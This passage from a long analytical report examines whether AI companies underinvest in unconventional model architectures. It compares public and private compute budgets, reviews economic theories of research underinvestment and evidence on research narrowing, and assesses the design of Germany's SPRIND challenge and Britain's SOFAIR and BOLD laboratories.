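P is yearly public spending on unconventional architectures, R is the company's R&D compute, and f is the share of R that goes to final training runs.

This example assumes that governments spend $150 million a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Subtracting the 9.6% that went to final runs leaves about $4.5 billion, which gives a break-even share of 3.3%. The break-even share falls to 1.6% in 2025 if OpenAI's R&D payments to Microsoft are a fair measure of its R&D compute and final runs took the same percentage. With the $30 billion estimate for 2026, it falls to 0.55%. Public spending is held constant, so the whole drop comes from the growth of OpenAI's budget.

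Subtracting the cost of serving users from the total gives an approximate check on the 2026 figure. Sacra reports a projected serving cost of $14.1 billion for 2026, which leaves $35.9 billion of the $50 billion for R&D and a break-even share of 0.46%. The check is only approximate because Sacra's figure for 2025, $8.4 billion, is more than OpenAI's entire audited cost of revenue that year, so the two sources must count serving costs differently.

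The next table starts from the 2026 result of 0.55% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Governments spend $10 million | 0.04% |
| Governments spend $75 million | 0.28% |
| Only half of the $150 million buys computing | 0.28% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute is $20 billion | 0.83% |
| Final runs take 22.6% of R&D compute, as at MiniMax | 0.65% |
| Final runs take half of R&D compute | 1.0% |
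| OpenAI pays $2 per GPU-hour while public projects pay $2.95 | 0.37% |
| The comparison adds $15 billion of R&D compute at Anthropic | 0.37% |
| All public money pays for a machine as cheap and busy as JUPITER | 3.5% |

The share of computing that goes to final runs is uncertain, but it has little effect on the comparison, while the public amount has a much larger one. The earlier estimate for the United States was $10 million to $75 million a year, not counting defence research, so $150 million is generous for that country alone. The comparison also depends on how governments provide computing. On a well-used public machine, $150 million would supply hours worth about $950 million at market price, but the last row assumes that all those hours go to unconventional architectures.

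Even at the top of the American range, the US government would be spending more than OpenAI on this work only if OpenAI devoted less than about 0.3% of its exploratory computing to it. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as unconventional. If hybrids count, OpenAI could pass $75 million with four training runs the size of NVIDIA's largest Nemotron-H model. If the term covers only designs that drop attention, or that no longer generate text one token at a time, OpenAI has published too little to show whether its share is below 0.3%.

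### Who owns the clusters and who releases the models

The private sector's share of the computing power in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The combined computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7.

Pilz and Rahman, who worked on the dataset, estimate that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. But the true public share may be well below 20%, because governments usually announce their supercomputers and companies often don't disclose theirs. If public bodies owned a fifth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's total, they would have the computing power of about 140 JUPITERs, far more than governments have announced. Part of the mismatch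 comes from timing, since private capacity kept growing after the cluster data ended.

Who owns the computers is also only a rough guide to who does the research. Start-ups can win time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Britain, and universities rent chips from commercial clouds.

Industry's lead looks even larger in counts of notable models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies alone produced 87, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff select models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census.

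This count is a poor measure of who invents architectures. It credits a model to the organisations that built it, so Alibaba is credited with a hybrid whose recurrent layers came partly from academic research. A cheap experiment that introduces a new layer may not be counted. The single academic model also understates universities' involvement, because they contribute to joint projects too. Tsinghua University alone contributed to four of the 2025 models. The 91.6% figure is better evidence of who can afford to train and release a prominent model.

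### Comparisons that mislead

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson put AI spending by non-defence US federal agencies in 2021 at $1.5 billion, and Alphabet's spending on DeepMind in 2019 at the same amount. People who repeat this well-known comparison often call the federal money "academic", although the agencies also fund companies and their own laboratories.

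The DeepMind figure is doubtful too. The company's 2019 accounts show operating costs of about £717 million (roughly $0.9 billion). They also show that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to DeepMind (about $1.5 billion when the accounts became public). The comparison may therefore have counted several years of lending as one year's spending. Both amounts are also too old to describe the balance in 2026.

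Data-centre investment is even less comparable to research grants. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest nearly $700 billion in AI this year, about 725 times what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. NSF's money mostly pays for people and projects. Part of the $700 billion goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and much of the new capacity will serve customers.

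Comparing only research computing budgets is fairer, but the ratio still depends on which public programme is used. OpenAI's estimated $30 billion is about 1,300 times the $23 million that NAIRR could spend on chips. It is only 29 times the Department of Energy's $1.04 billion programme for advanced computing, which serves all of the department's sciences.

Long contracts cause a similar problem. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The payments would total about $45 billion if the agreement ran to term, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time. The right figure to compare with a yearly public budget is $15 billion, minus the share for computing that serves Anthropic's customers.

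## Why firms may underfund unconventional approaches, and whether they do

A company can spend a thousand times as much as a public programme and still spend too little on some kinds of research. Economists say a firm underinvests if it turns down a project whose expected benefit to society exceeds its cost, which can happen when the firm would keep only a small part of that benefit. The theory has strong support, but several exceptions to it apply well to AI companies, and there is little direct evidence about architecture research.

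### When a valuable project loses money for the firm

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies may underfund basic research because they often can't use the results, which turn out to matter in fields where they sell nothing. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why a market economy would spend too little on research: the results are uncertain, inventors can charge for only part of the benefit, and any price on knowledge discourages people from using it, even though an additional user would cost almost nothing. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, because its results mainly help other researchers.

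Google's work on the transformer, for example, largely benefited others. Google researchers published the design in 2017 and the company patented it in the US, but OpenAI and other rivals built their main products on it.

Suppose a new architecture costs $100 million to develop and has a 5% chance of creating $10 billion of value, counting the gains to the developer, its rivals and their customers. The expected benefit to society is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million, which is five times the cost. A firm that can keep 10% of the value expects only $50 million, so it declines. The firm breaks even when

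captured share × chance of success × total value = cost

In this case the captured share has to be 20%. If the firm can keep more, it goes ahead without public money. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 20% |
| The chance of success is 2% | 50% |
| Another project would earn $150 million from the same chips and staff | 30% |
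| The value arrives after five years, and the firm wants a 20% yearly return | 50% |
| A $10 million test stops 75% of such projects, all of them failures | 6.5% |

Competition for computing and tight release schedules both raise the threshold for funding an unconventional approach. OpenAI rations chips among its teams, so an architecture experiment has to be worth more than the project it displaces. A team that must release a model within months has little reason to wait five years for a result. Society can be more patient, since at a yearly discount rate of 5%, the $500 million would still be worth about $390 million after a five-year delay.

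Cheap tests lower the threshold for funding a project. In the last row of the table, the firm spends the remaining $90 million on only a quarter of the projects, so the average cost per project is $32.5 million. A firm that keeps 10% of the value would now go ahead. Underinvestment is therefore less likely for a new layer that researchers can judge in a scaling study than for a design whose value becomes clear only in a very large run.

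Large companies can also reduce their risk by funding many small projects, and Arrow pointed out that a corporation that does this acts as its own insurance company. One project with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, but a firm with 20 such projects, all independent, has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Investors can spread their money too. In *Better Wings*, the venture firm GV notes that some backers of the established AI laboratories have also invested in Flapping Airplanes.

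In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson wrote that neither he nor Arrow had seen the problem with treating uncertainty as a set of known odds. In many real cases, researchers did not imagine the path their work would take. The 5% in the example illustrates the argument, but a funder has no reliable way to find the true figure for an untested architecture.

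### When a new design replaces the firm's own product

An established firm may also gain less than a newcomer from the same invention. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of producing a design worth $2.5 billion to whichever firm owns it. A start-up with no existing profits at risk would fund the project, because its expected return is $125 million. An established company that would lose $1 billion of profit on its current product would gain only $1.5 billion from success. Its expected return is $75 million, less than the project's cost, so it would decline.

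Arrow proved a version of this for inventions that reduce the cost of each unit. He compared a monopolist that invents for itself with an outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units when the price is p, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. Firms in a competitive industry charge 60 and together sell 40 units.

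| | Cost falls from 60 to 50 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's extra profit | 225 | 1,625 |
| Outside inventor's royalties | 400 | 2,025 |
| Royalties divided by extra profit | 1.8 | 1.2 |

When the cost falls to 50, the outside inventor can collect a royalty of 10 on all 40 units, or 400 in total. The monopolist lowers its price to 75 and sells 25 units, which raises its profit from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. When the cost falls to 10, the outside inventor's gain exceeds the monopolist's by a larger amount but a smaller proportion. A monopolist's existing profit is therefore a relatively weak reason to reject a radical improvement.

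This argument applies only partly to AI companies. Arrow used "monopoly" to mean a market that new firms cannot enter, and he treated a temporary lead over possible entrants as closer to competition. A company that expects a rival to take its customers expects to lose its old profit whether or not it invests. Developers can also put a new architecture inside an existing product, as Moonshot AI did with its hybrid layers. They would still have to replace software and retrain staff, but they could keep selling the same service.

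### Copying, secrecy and learning from rivals

Competitors can copy AI research quickly. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced reasoning models of their own within months, some with much less training compute.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Thinking Machines lost two founders to OpenAI and another to Meta. A start-up that tries to sell an idea also faces a problem Arrow described, which is that the buyer can't judge what the idea is worth without seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it.

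Copying a rival's model takes time and is only partial. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train its own model. Companies can also train on a rival's answers, which Epoch thinks may save several times as much compute as they then use. This transfers some of the model's abilities but doesn't reveal its architecture. If an architecture's main advantage is lower running costs, its developer can keep that advantage for longer.

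Secrecy can therefore make the project in the example profitable. Suppose it raises the developer's share from 10% to 50% but halves the total value to $5 billion, because nobody else can build on the design. The firm now expects $125 million and goes ahead. The expected benefit to society falls from $500 million to $250 million, which is still better than no project. A company may also publish its research to attract staff, so it must weigh recruitment against the advantage of secrecy.

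The chance to lower serving costs gives firms another reason to invest. Sacra projected that OpenAI would spend $14.1 billion on serving its models in 2026. A design that cut this by 10% would save $1.41 billion a year. With a 5% chance of success, two years of savings would have an expected value of $141 million, enough to justify the $100 million project even if nobody else benefited. However, competition might force OpenAI to pass some of the savings on to customers. These savings also give a firm no reason to fund a design that would mainly benefit other industries.

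Companies also do research so that they can understand other people's discoveries, an ability the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called absorptive capacity. They argued that a firm with more outside ideas to learn from may do more research of its own, which reverses part of the usual reasoning. In the original example, the firm that keeps 10% of the value would go ahead if the project also improved its ability to use other discoveries by an amount worth at least $50 million.

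*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) describes two cases where companies had good reasons to pay for basic research. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how Bell Labs supported astrophysics because of its connection with microwave transmission. Nelson described how the chemical company DuPont let Wallace Carothers study long molecules with no product in mind, because it expected any breakthrough in the field to be useful. The work led to nylon. These cases explain why firms do some basic research, but they don't show whether they do enough.

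### How one design becomes hard to leave

A technology can become more attractive because many people already use it. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David studied this process, known as lock-in. An early lead brings in users, who make it worthwhile to train staff and build compatible products, and these attract more users. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, although economists still dispute whether its rivals were better. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) also cites nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor design less suited to civilian use.

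Lock-in in AI comes partly from chips and software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large multiplications involved. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs, chips originally developed for graphics.

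Specialised chips could delay another idea in the same way. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. A new generation of chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makers needed a use for it that would last more than three years. Those sums were affordable for a design with millions of users, but hard to afford for one that had never been tested at scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers and text diffusion models.

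Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the algorithm, as Yang and colleagues did when they rearranged DeltaNet's calculations to suit GPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would also give chip makers a reason to produce it.

A poor fit with existing chips is also a real cost, and firms are right to consider it. The market fails when many projects would benefit from a shared tool, such as fast software for recurrent layers, but no single project would gain enough to justify paying for it. The first team to build the tool would bear the whole expense, and later teams would use it for free.

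Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, shows how research can have too little variety even when hardware is not an obstacle. In his simplest model, a researcher divides time between a technology in use now and an alternative that may replace it in the next period. Improving the current technology earns money immediately. Improving the alternative earns money only if the switch happens and nobody else has produced a better version by then. If someone has, society still benefits from the earlier work, but the researcher earns nothing from it.

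The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. Suppose the switch has a 50% chance of happening, someone else has a 50% chance of overtaking the work, each improvement raises quality by half, and the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent. Under Acemoglu's equations, the researcher then spends about 4% of their time on the alternative, while the best share for society is about 13%. If someone else is certain to overtake the work, the researcher spends no time on the alternative, and the best share for society rises to about 16%.

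AI architectures improve quickly, so the risk of being overtaken is probably high. But even the best division of research time in this example puts more than four-fifths of it into the current technology, so the concentration of laboratories on transformers doesn't prove that they neglect the alternatives. Acemoglu adds that differences between researchers can reduce the problem, because some will expect the switch sooner or prefer the unusual topic for reasons other than money.

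The transformer may also dominate because it works better. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, older recurrent networks needed many times as much compute to match it, and the gap grew with scale. MiniMax returned to full attention after its hybrid model showed weaknesses in reasoning. These results are good reasons for companies to prefer attention to the alternatives tested, but they provide much less evidence about designs that nobody has developed as carefully.

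### What researchers and investors say

Several researchers who left large laboratories say that pressure to improve existing models has crowded out other work. Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google and co-founded the Japanese company Sakana AI. At a TED AI conference in October 2025, he argued that more money and talent had narrowed the field, because researchers feared a competitor would publish first. He recalled that the transformer had grown out of informal conversations, without pressure from managers to work on a particular problem.

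Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning at OpenAI, left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence said in a podcast that he had some ideas that seemed promising and wanted to investigate them. He also said that AI was returning to an "age of research" after several years in which companies had concentrated on scaling.

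These researchers know how large laboratories make decisions, but they have reasons to emphasise the limits of their former employers. Jones and Sutskever run companies that need investors to believe in another approach. None of the three statements includes the number of architecture projects that a company rejected, or evidence of how those projects would have turned out.

GV has a similar interest in criticising the "scale orthodoxy" of the major laboratories. It co-led Flapping Airplanes' first funding rounds, so it profits if others come to share its opinion. GV is also the venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet can therefore own part of a company pursuing an alternative approach even if Google DeepMind gives that approach no chips. A company's laboratory budget alone can overstate its commitment to one design.

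Leaders of the large laboratories, including OpenAI's Mark Chen, reject the claim that they have given up on research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on a December 2025 podcast that the company split its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expected both to be necessary. He did not say how much of that effort went to architectures, and innovation would also include better training methods and new sources of data.

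Sun's explanation of why MiniMax returned to full attention is a more specific defence of the mainstream choice, because outsiders can compare it with the company's test results.

Some investors doubt that the new laboratories will do better. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal that most of them would improve on existing models only slightly, and not enough to matter. If he is right, a large company could reasonably decline many of the same projects. But he was talking about profits, and a small improvement that everyone can use might still be worth its cost to society.

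### Whether AI research has become narrower

Klinger and colleagues, two of whom worked at the British innovation foundation Nesta, looked for evidence of narrowing in research papers. They started with 1.84 million papers posted online up to August 2020 and used the papers' subject labels and vocabulary to find those about AI. An algorithm then sorted the words in their summaries into topics. After removing vague topics, the team had about 560, and used them to measure variety in three ways:

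- Balance measures how evenly the papers are spread across the topics.
- Weitzman diversity measures how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two, so a field scores highly if many of its papers are on topics far apart from each other.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when the team changed its method of finding AI papers, used another topic algorithm, or took the same number of papers from each year. Some versions showed a decline towards the end, but most of the evidence suggests that variety levelled off, which is a weaker finding than the "narrowing" in the paper's title.

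The study also compared papers with a company author to papers without one. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all published after 2015, the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware. Academics did more work on health, ethics and older optimisation methods.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations to test whether companies' research was narrower than that of other institutions with a similar number of papers. Judging by the published t-values, only five show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The results table also puts significance stars on many of the others, including some with t-values close to zero, so the stars are unreliable.

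Three of the five clear results come from regressions that include a separate term for each organisation. These results are hard to interpret, because an organisation that is a company in one year is normally a company in every year, so its separate term already captures whether it is a company. Two of the nine regressions without such terms show a clear difference. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

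Company papers had more influence than their number suggests, averaging 26.5 citations compared with 13.6 for other papers. They still had about twice as many after the team adjusted for publication year, topic and collaboration size. Other researchers may therefore follow companies' choice of topics, but the team did not test whether they do.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) provide a partial update in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*. They sorted about 494,000 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics and found that inequality between the topics fell from 1990 until about 2012, then rose. They suggest that deep learning may have overshadowed other subjects, and describe the result as consistent with the earlier study.

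The two studies agree less on timing. For 2012 to 2017, one shows variety increasing and the other shows topics becoming more unequal. The difference may come from the papers they include, since one uses preprints and the other published work. It may also come from the measures, because inequality can rise while researchers open up new topics. The data in Zhou and colleagues' study end in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so neither study covers the years when spending on large language models grew fastest.

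Neither study measures the variety of architectures. A transformer for reading medical scans and one for translation fall under different topics, so a field could look varied while using the same design everywhere. Two very different language-model architectures could also fall under one topic. In Klinger and colleagues' data, companies were even over-represented in work on recurrent networks, the family that today's main alternatives to attention come from.

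Less variety can also be a sign of progress. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may keep working on old methods because they lack the skills or equipment to adopt better ones. If those researchers switch to a better method, the field becomes narrower and more productive. Researchers studying underinvestment therefore need to measure the value of the neglected work as well as its share of papers.

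### How much of the benefit firms keep

Economists have tried to measure the difference between the private and social benefits of research in other industries. Akcigit and colleagues used data on French firms from 2000 to 2006 to estimate a model of basic and applied research. They found that firms ignored 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brought to others. In the model, this poor division of research effort reduced welfare as much as a 4.6% cut in consumption would.

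In the model, the total amount of research was close to the best level, but firms did too little basic research and too much applied research. If AI companies behave the same way, large R&D budgets are no evidence that they spend enough on new architectures, because the money may go to many similar improvements to existing AI models.

The French data also show that firms active in more industries devote a larger share of their research to basic work. Nelson's argument predicts this, because such firms have more places to use an unexpected result. A company that sells one AI model to hospitals, banks and programmers may therefore capture more of the benefit of its basic research than a typical French manufacturer. It would find a new architecture less attractive if it worked only for protein shapes or robots.

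Other estimates of the share innovators capture vary widely. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that the social return to R&D by American companies was at least twice the private return. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. These figures measure different things, since the first concerns the return on R&D spending and the second includes the benefits that consumers receive over many years as prices fall.

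Applied roughly to the original example, these estimates lead to opposite decisions. A firm that kept half the value would expect $250 million and pay the $100 million, while one that kept 2.2% would expect $11 million and refuse. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI architectures, so the size of any underinvestment is unknown.

The general presumption is still that firms do too little research without public support. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, considers serious theoretical objections to this view and concludes that the evidence supports it. That is a good reason to examine architecture research, but underinvestment on average across the economy doesn't show that a particular design deserves funding.

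### What hybrids and new laboratories show

Alibaba, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA have all trained large hybrid models with recurrent layers, which rules out the strongest version of the claim, that large companies ignore every alternative to the plain transformer. These designs fit the theory's predictions about private incentives, since they reduce serving costs, keep some attention and can be used in existing products.

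The history of DeltaNet is also some evidence of underinvestment. Companies paid for the large training runs only after others, partly with public grants, had reduced the technical risk, as the spillover argument predicts. But the companies may have been right to wait, because the first version performed worse than a transformer and nobody knew whether anyone would find a faster training method.

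The new research-first laboratories show that private investors will also fund ideas further from current designs. AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are both developing different kinds of model. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, and Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion in two rounds, the first of $180 million and the second of $1 billion. Stefano Ermon of Stanford raised $50 million for Inception, which develops text diffusion models, a design that *Beyond Moore's Law* warns the industry might neglect. These investors fit Acemoglu's description of people whose different beliefs add variety to research.

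Unconventional approaches may still be underfunded despite the funding rounds. The two companies raised a total of about $2.2 billion in 2026, about 1% of the $222 billion that US AI start-ups raised in 2025. Investors have mostly chosen founders with strong reputations or connections, so a good idea from an unknown group may go unfunded. Investors also need a return within several years and have a reason to keep successful results private.

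Some parts of the field could even have too much money. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model by Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani in which competitors crowd into areas that seem to promise high returns and leave other problems unexplored. For example, several laboratories may now be duplicating experiments on world models while few work on basic questions about memory. Total spending on unconventional approaches would then look high, even though some approaches were still underfunded.

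### Telling underinvestment from sound judgement

A company that rejects a new architecture may be ignoring benefits to others, or it may have judged correctly that the design won't work. Acemoglu warns that even if several rejected ideas later succeeded, this would not show that more variety was worth its expected cost at the time, because a fair assessment also has to count the rejected ideas that failed.

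More useful evidence would come from comparing groups of projects:

| What to compare | Result that suggests underinvestment | Result that suggests sound judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that companies narrowly rejected and narrowly accepted | The rejected designs do equally well when someone else tests them, and bring larger benefits to others | The rejected designs mostly fail |
| New layers before and after experts write fast software for them | Many catch up with attention at a modest cost | They remain slower or less accurate |
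| Designs with large private savings and designs with mostly public benefits | Companies fund the first group much more often at the same chance of success | Funding follows the chance of success and the total benefit |
| Promising published designs with and without a large test | Those that receive a test often beat the transformer | Few keep their early lead |

The first comparison would be the most informative but the hardest, because companies rarely publish their rejected proposals. They could give an independent researcher confidential access to the proposals and the reasons for each decision. Without that access, an outsider could start with published designs that did well in small tests but that nobody has tried at a larger scale.

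The number of tests matters because most unconventional designs fail. Suppose 5% of them would still beat the transformer at the end of a scaling study. A programme that tested 20 designs would have a 36% chance of finding no winner, so 20 failures would prove little. With 60 designs, the chance of finding none would fall to about 5%. If all 60 failed, the companies' lack of interest would look much more reasonable.

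Computing for a scaling study of a new design and a transformer would cost up to $18,000, the price given earlier, so 60 studies would cost up to about $1.1 million. Salaries would cost more than the computing, especially if each design needed its own software. The studies would also miss any architecture whose advantage appears only in much larger models. If a design did beat the transformer at one billion parameters, that would not yet show that it was worth the cost of developing it.

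## Designing a public programme for new architectures, or judging one

In 2026 Germany and Britain each began paying researchers to look for alternatives to today's AI designs. The German programme funds ten start-ups and will drop most of them within two years. The British one funds two university laboratories for up to six years. Neither had announced technical results by early December, so for now a funder can learn mainly from their rules.

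### SPRIND's Next Frontier AI Challenge

SPRIND, the German innovation agency, wants to create three European laboratories that can compete with the leading American and Chinese ones. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, sets out three stages:

| Stage | Teams | Money per team | Length and review date | Main technical milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Up to €3 million | 7 months, February 2027 | First evidence for the idea, such as a technical report |
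| 2 | Up to 6 | Up to €8 million | 8 months, October 2027 | Claims about scaling confirmed or refuted, and a 5- to 10-fold gain on a relevant measure |
| 3 | Up to 3 | Up to €15.5 million | 9 months, July 2028 | A working prototype that users are testing |

If SPRIND fills every place, the three stages cost €30 million, €48 million and €46.5 million, for a total of €124.5 million out of a €125 million budget. After each stage, a jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop.

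Applicants had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on one important measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. In July 2026 the jury chose ten teams from five countries (SPRIND, 2026). Their projects include world models for robots, models that work on live sensor data, and the automation of scientific research. One team is training a model on the parameters of other neural networks to make language models more efficient. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* lists state-space models and text diffusion among the approaches open to applicants, but the published descriptions of the winners mention neither. SPRIND has named only eight of the teams, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money will go to testing new architectures.

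The tenfold rule keeps out minor refinements, but it could also keep out good architectures. The transformer itself fell short of a tenfold gain in the smallest tests, Olmo Hybrid's saving in tokens was far below the threshold, and the first DeltaNet offered no gain over a transformer. Applicants can also easily promise a tenfold gain, especially when they choose the measure. A funder could instead ask applicants to forecast how a design's advantage will change with size, and then test the forecast.

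The first award of €3 million (about $3.5 million) is large enough for a serious experiment. Ten people paid an average of $150,000 a year would cost $0.9 million over seven months, and the rest would pay for three runs of the 7-billion-parameter example at the late-November price. The €26.5 million that a winner receives over all three stages is only about a ninth of the cost of a 10²⁶-FLOP run, so SPRIND plans to help each winner raise up to €1 billion from investors, though it warned in its early terms that it could not guarantee this.

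### Britain's SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories

UKRI, the British research funder, planned to fund one laboratory with up to £40 million. In June 2026 it announced two, which will share up to £60 million. The change spreads the risk but lowers the maximum per laboratory from £40 million to an average of £30 million.

University College London leads SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. SOFAIR will explore new architectures, including some that run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, with University College London and Imperial College London. BOLD focuses on learning algorithms, robots and systems that work alongside people, so SOFAIR is closer to architecture research.

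Each laboratory starts with about £8 million. UKRI's call for applications, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, offered up to £6 million for 18 months of research and £1.9 million to train at least ten doctoral students over six years. It also offered three million GPU-hours on the public AI Research Resource for the first 18 months and two million a year afterwards. At the late-November price, the first three million hours are worth about $8.9 million, slightly more than the research grant. UKRI wrote these terms for a single laboratory and gave no new figure for computing time in its June announcement.

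UKRI scheduled an assessment for autumn 2026, before it releases the remaining £44 million or so. It had published no outcome by early December, and the call's target date is the start of February 2027. This is too early to judge an architecture. The University of Oxford reported that BOLD held its launch event around the beginning of September and was still looking for senior researchers. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026) says that the first application was deliberately simple and the later assessment would look more closely at partnerships and responsible innovation. Scientific results will matter more at the reviews UKRI expects to hold after about three and five years.

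The timing of UKRI's assessment protects staff, because UKRI wants people on temporary contracts to have at least six months' notice if their funding will stop. It also guarantees the doctoral students' funding whatever the outcome. SPRIND's teams may learn at the end of a seven-month stage that they are out of the competition, which makes joining one riskier for an experienced engineer.

### Choosing what to fund and on what terms

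Most untested designs will fail, which is a good reason to make many small awards. At the 5% success rate assumed earlier, a programme with ten teams has a 60% chance of finding no winner. If better selection raised each team's chance of success to 20%, that risk would fall to 11%. But many small awards take more work to review. If 19% of proposals succeed, as at the US National Science Foundation in 2025, making 200 awards would involve more than 1,000 proposals and, with three reviewers for each, over 3,000 reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a cybersecurity competition in which AI rejected half the applications before any person read them. Screening this way could easily disadvantage unusual ideas.

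A funder also has to choose between giving cash and giving computer time. Teams can spend cash on whichever is scarcer, people or chips, and in the early stages that is usually people. But a fixed sum buys less computing when chip prices rise. After H100 contract prices rose between October 2025 and March 2026, the same money bought 28% fewer hours. An award of GPU-hours moves this risk to the funder. UKRI provides both forms of support, while SPRIND's early terms made teams pay for computing out of their awards, with bulk discounts where the agency could negotiate them.

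A funder that provides computer time usually spends less on a public cluster than on rented chips, as JUPITER's costs show, but other users may get priority. UKRI can reschedule its laboratories' jobs when the government needs the machines for a national crisis or a large public project, although it promises advance notice. The first grant also excludes equipment worth more than £25,000, so a laboratory can't use it to buy an eight-chip machine as a backup. A delay matters little for small tests, but a large run needs hundreds of chips for weeks, so a programme should either reserve them on the public cluster before the project starts or keep enough cash to rent them.

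The application rules for a cluster can also favour established groups. In one competition for scientific projects, the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* considered applicants' previous use of GPUs and whether they needed more to make progress. These criteria reduce waste, but a mathematician with a promising new layer may have no record of using GPUs. A small trial allocation would let newcomers build one.

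Universities and companies suit different projects. UKRI excludes applicants based solely in industry, while SPRIND requires a European company and judges whether it can attract further investment. SPRIND's teams can offer shares to engineers, test products on customers and receive their first payment within days of selection. But the economic case for public money is strongest when most of a design's benefit goes to people other than its developer, and a company built on such a design may have little to sell. A jury that judges companies on their appeal to investors may therefore reject the projects that most need public funding. Universities can take on this work more easily, though they struggle to match industry salaries. Academic teams also tend to be small, which BOLD is trying to overcome by joining five research groups in one laboratory.

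Ownership stakes would let taxpayers share in a team's success. If SPRIND took 10% of each team, later funding rounds might reduce that to 5%. A 5% stake in a team that reached Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion valuation would be worth $300 million on paper, about twice the cost of the whole Challenge. SPRIND takes no shares, which makes its money more attractive to founders and leaves more room for private investors. Taking no shares also avoids a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a company gains from keeping the company's results secret.

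Even without a stake, SPRIND's rules encourage secrecy. A published paper counts towards the first milestone, but in the second stage SPRIND asks for "technical secrets" and proprietary datasets. Teams own their results, but if they fail to use them commercially, SPRIND can require them to license the results to others on fair terms, for up to three years after the agreement ends. By contrast, UKRI expects its laboratories to make data and code as open as possible. Open results produce larger spillovers, but a start-up's investors may value protected results more. A programme could compromise by letting a company keep its product code private but requiring it to publish the design, the comparison with a transformer and any failed tests within a year.

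### Dividing £100 million

A funder could combine small and large awards in one programme. The budget below uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 per pound, as in Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026).

| Part of the programme | Awards | Total | What one award could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 200 at £50,000 | £10 million | The $37,000 computing budget for comparing nine designs, plus about ten months of a British doctoral student's minimum stipend and fees |
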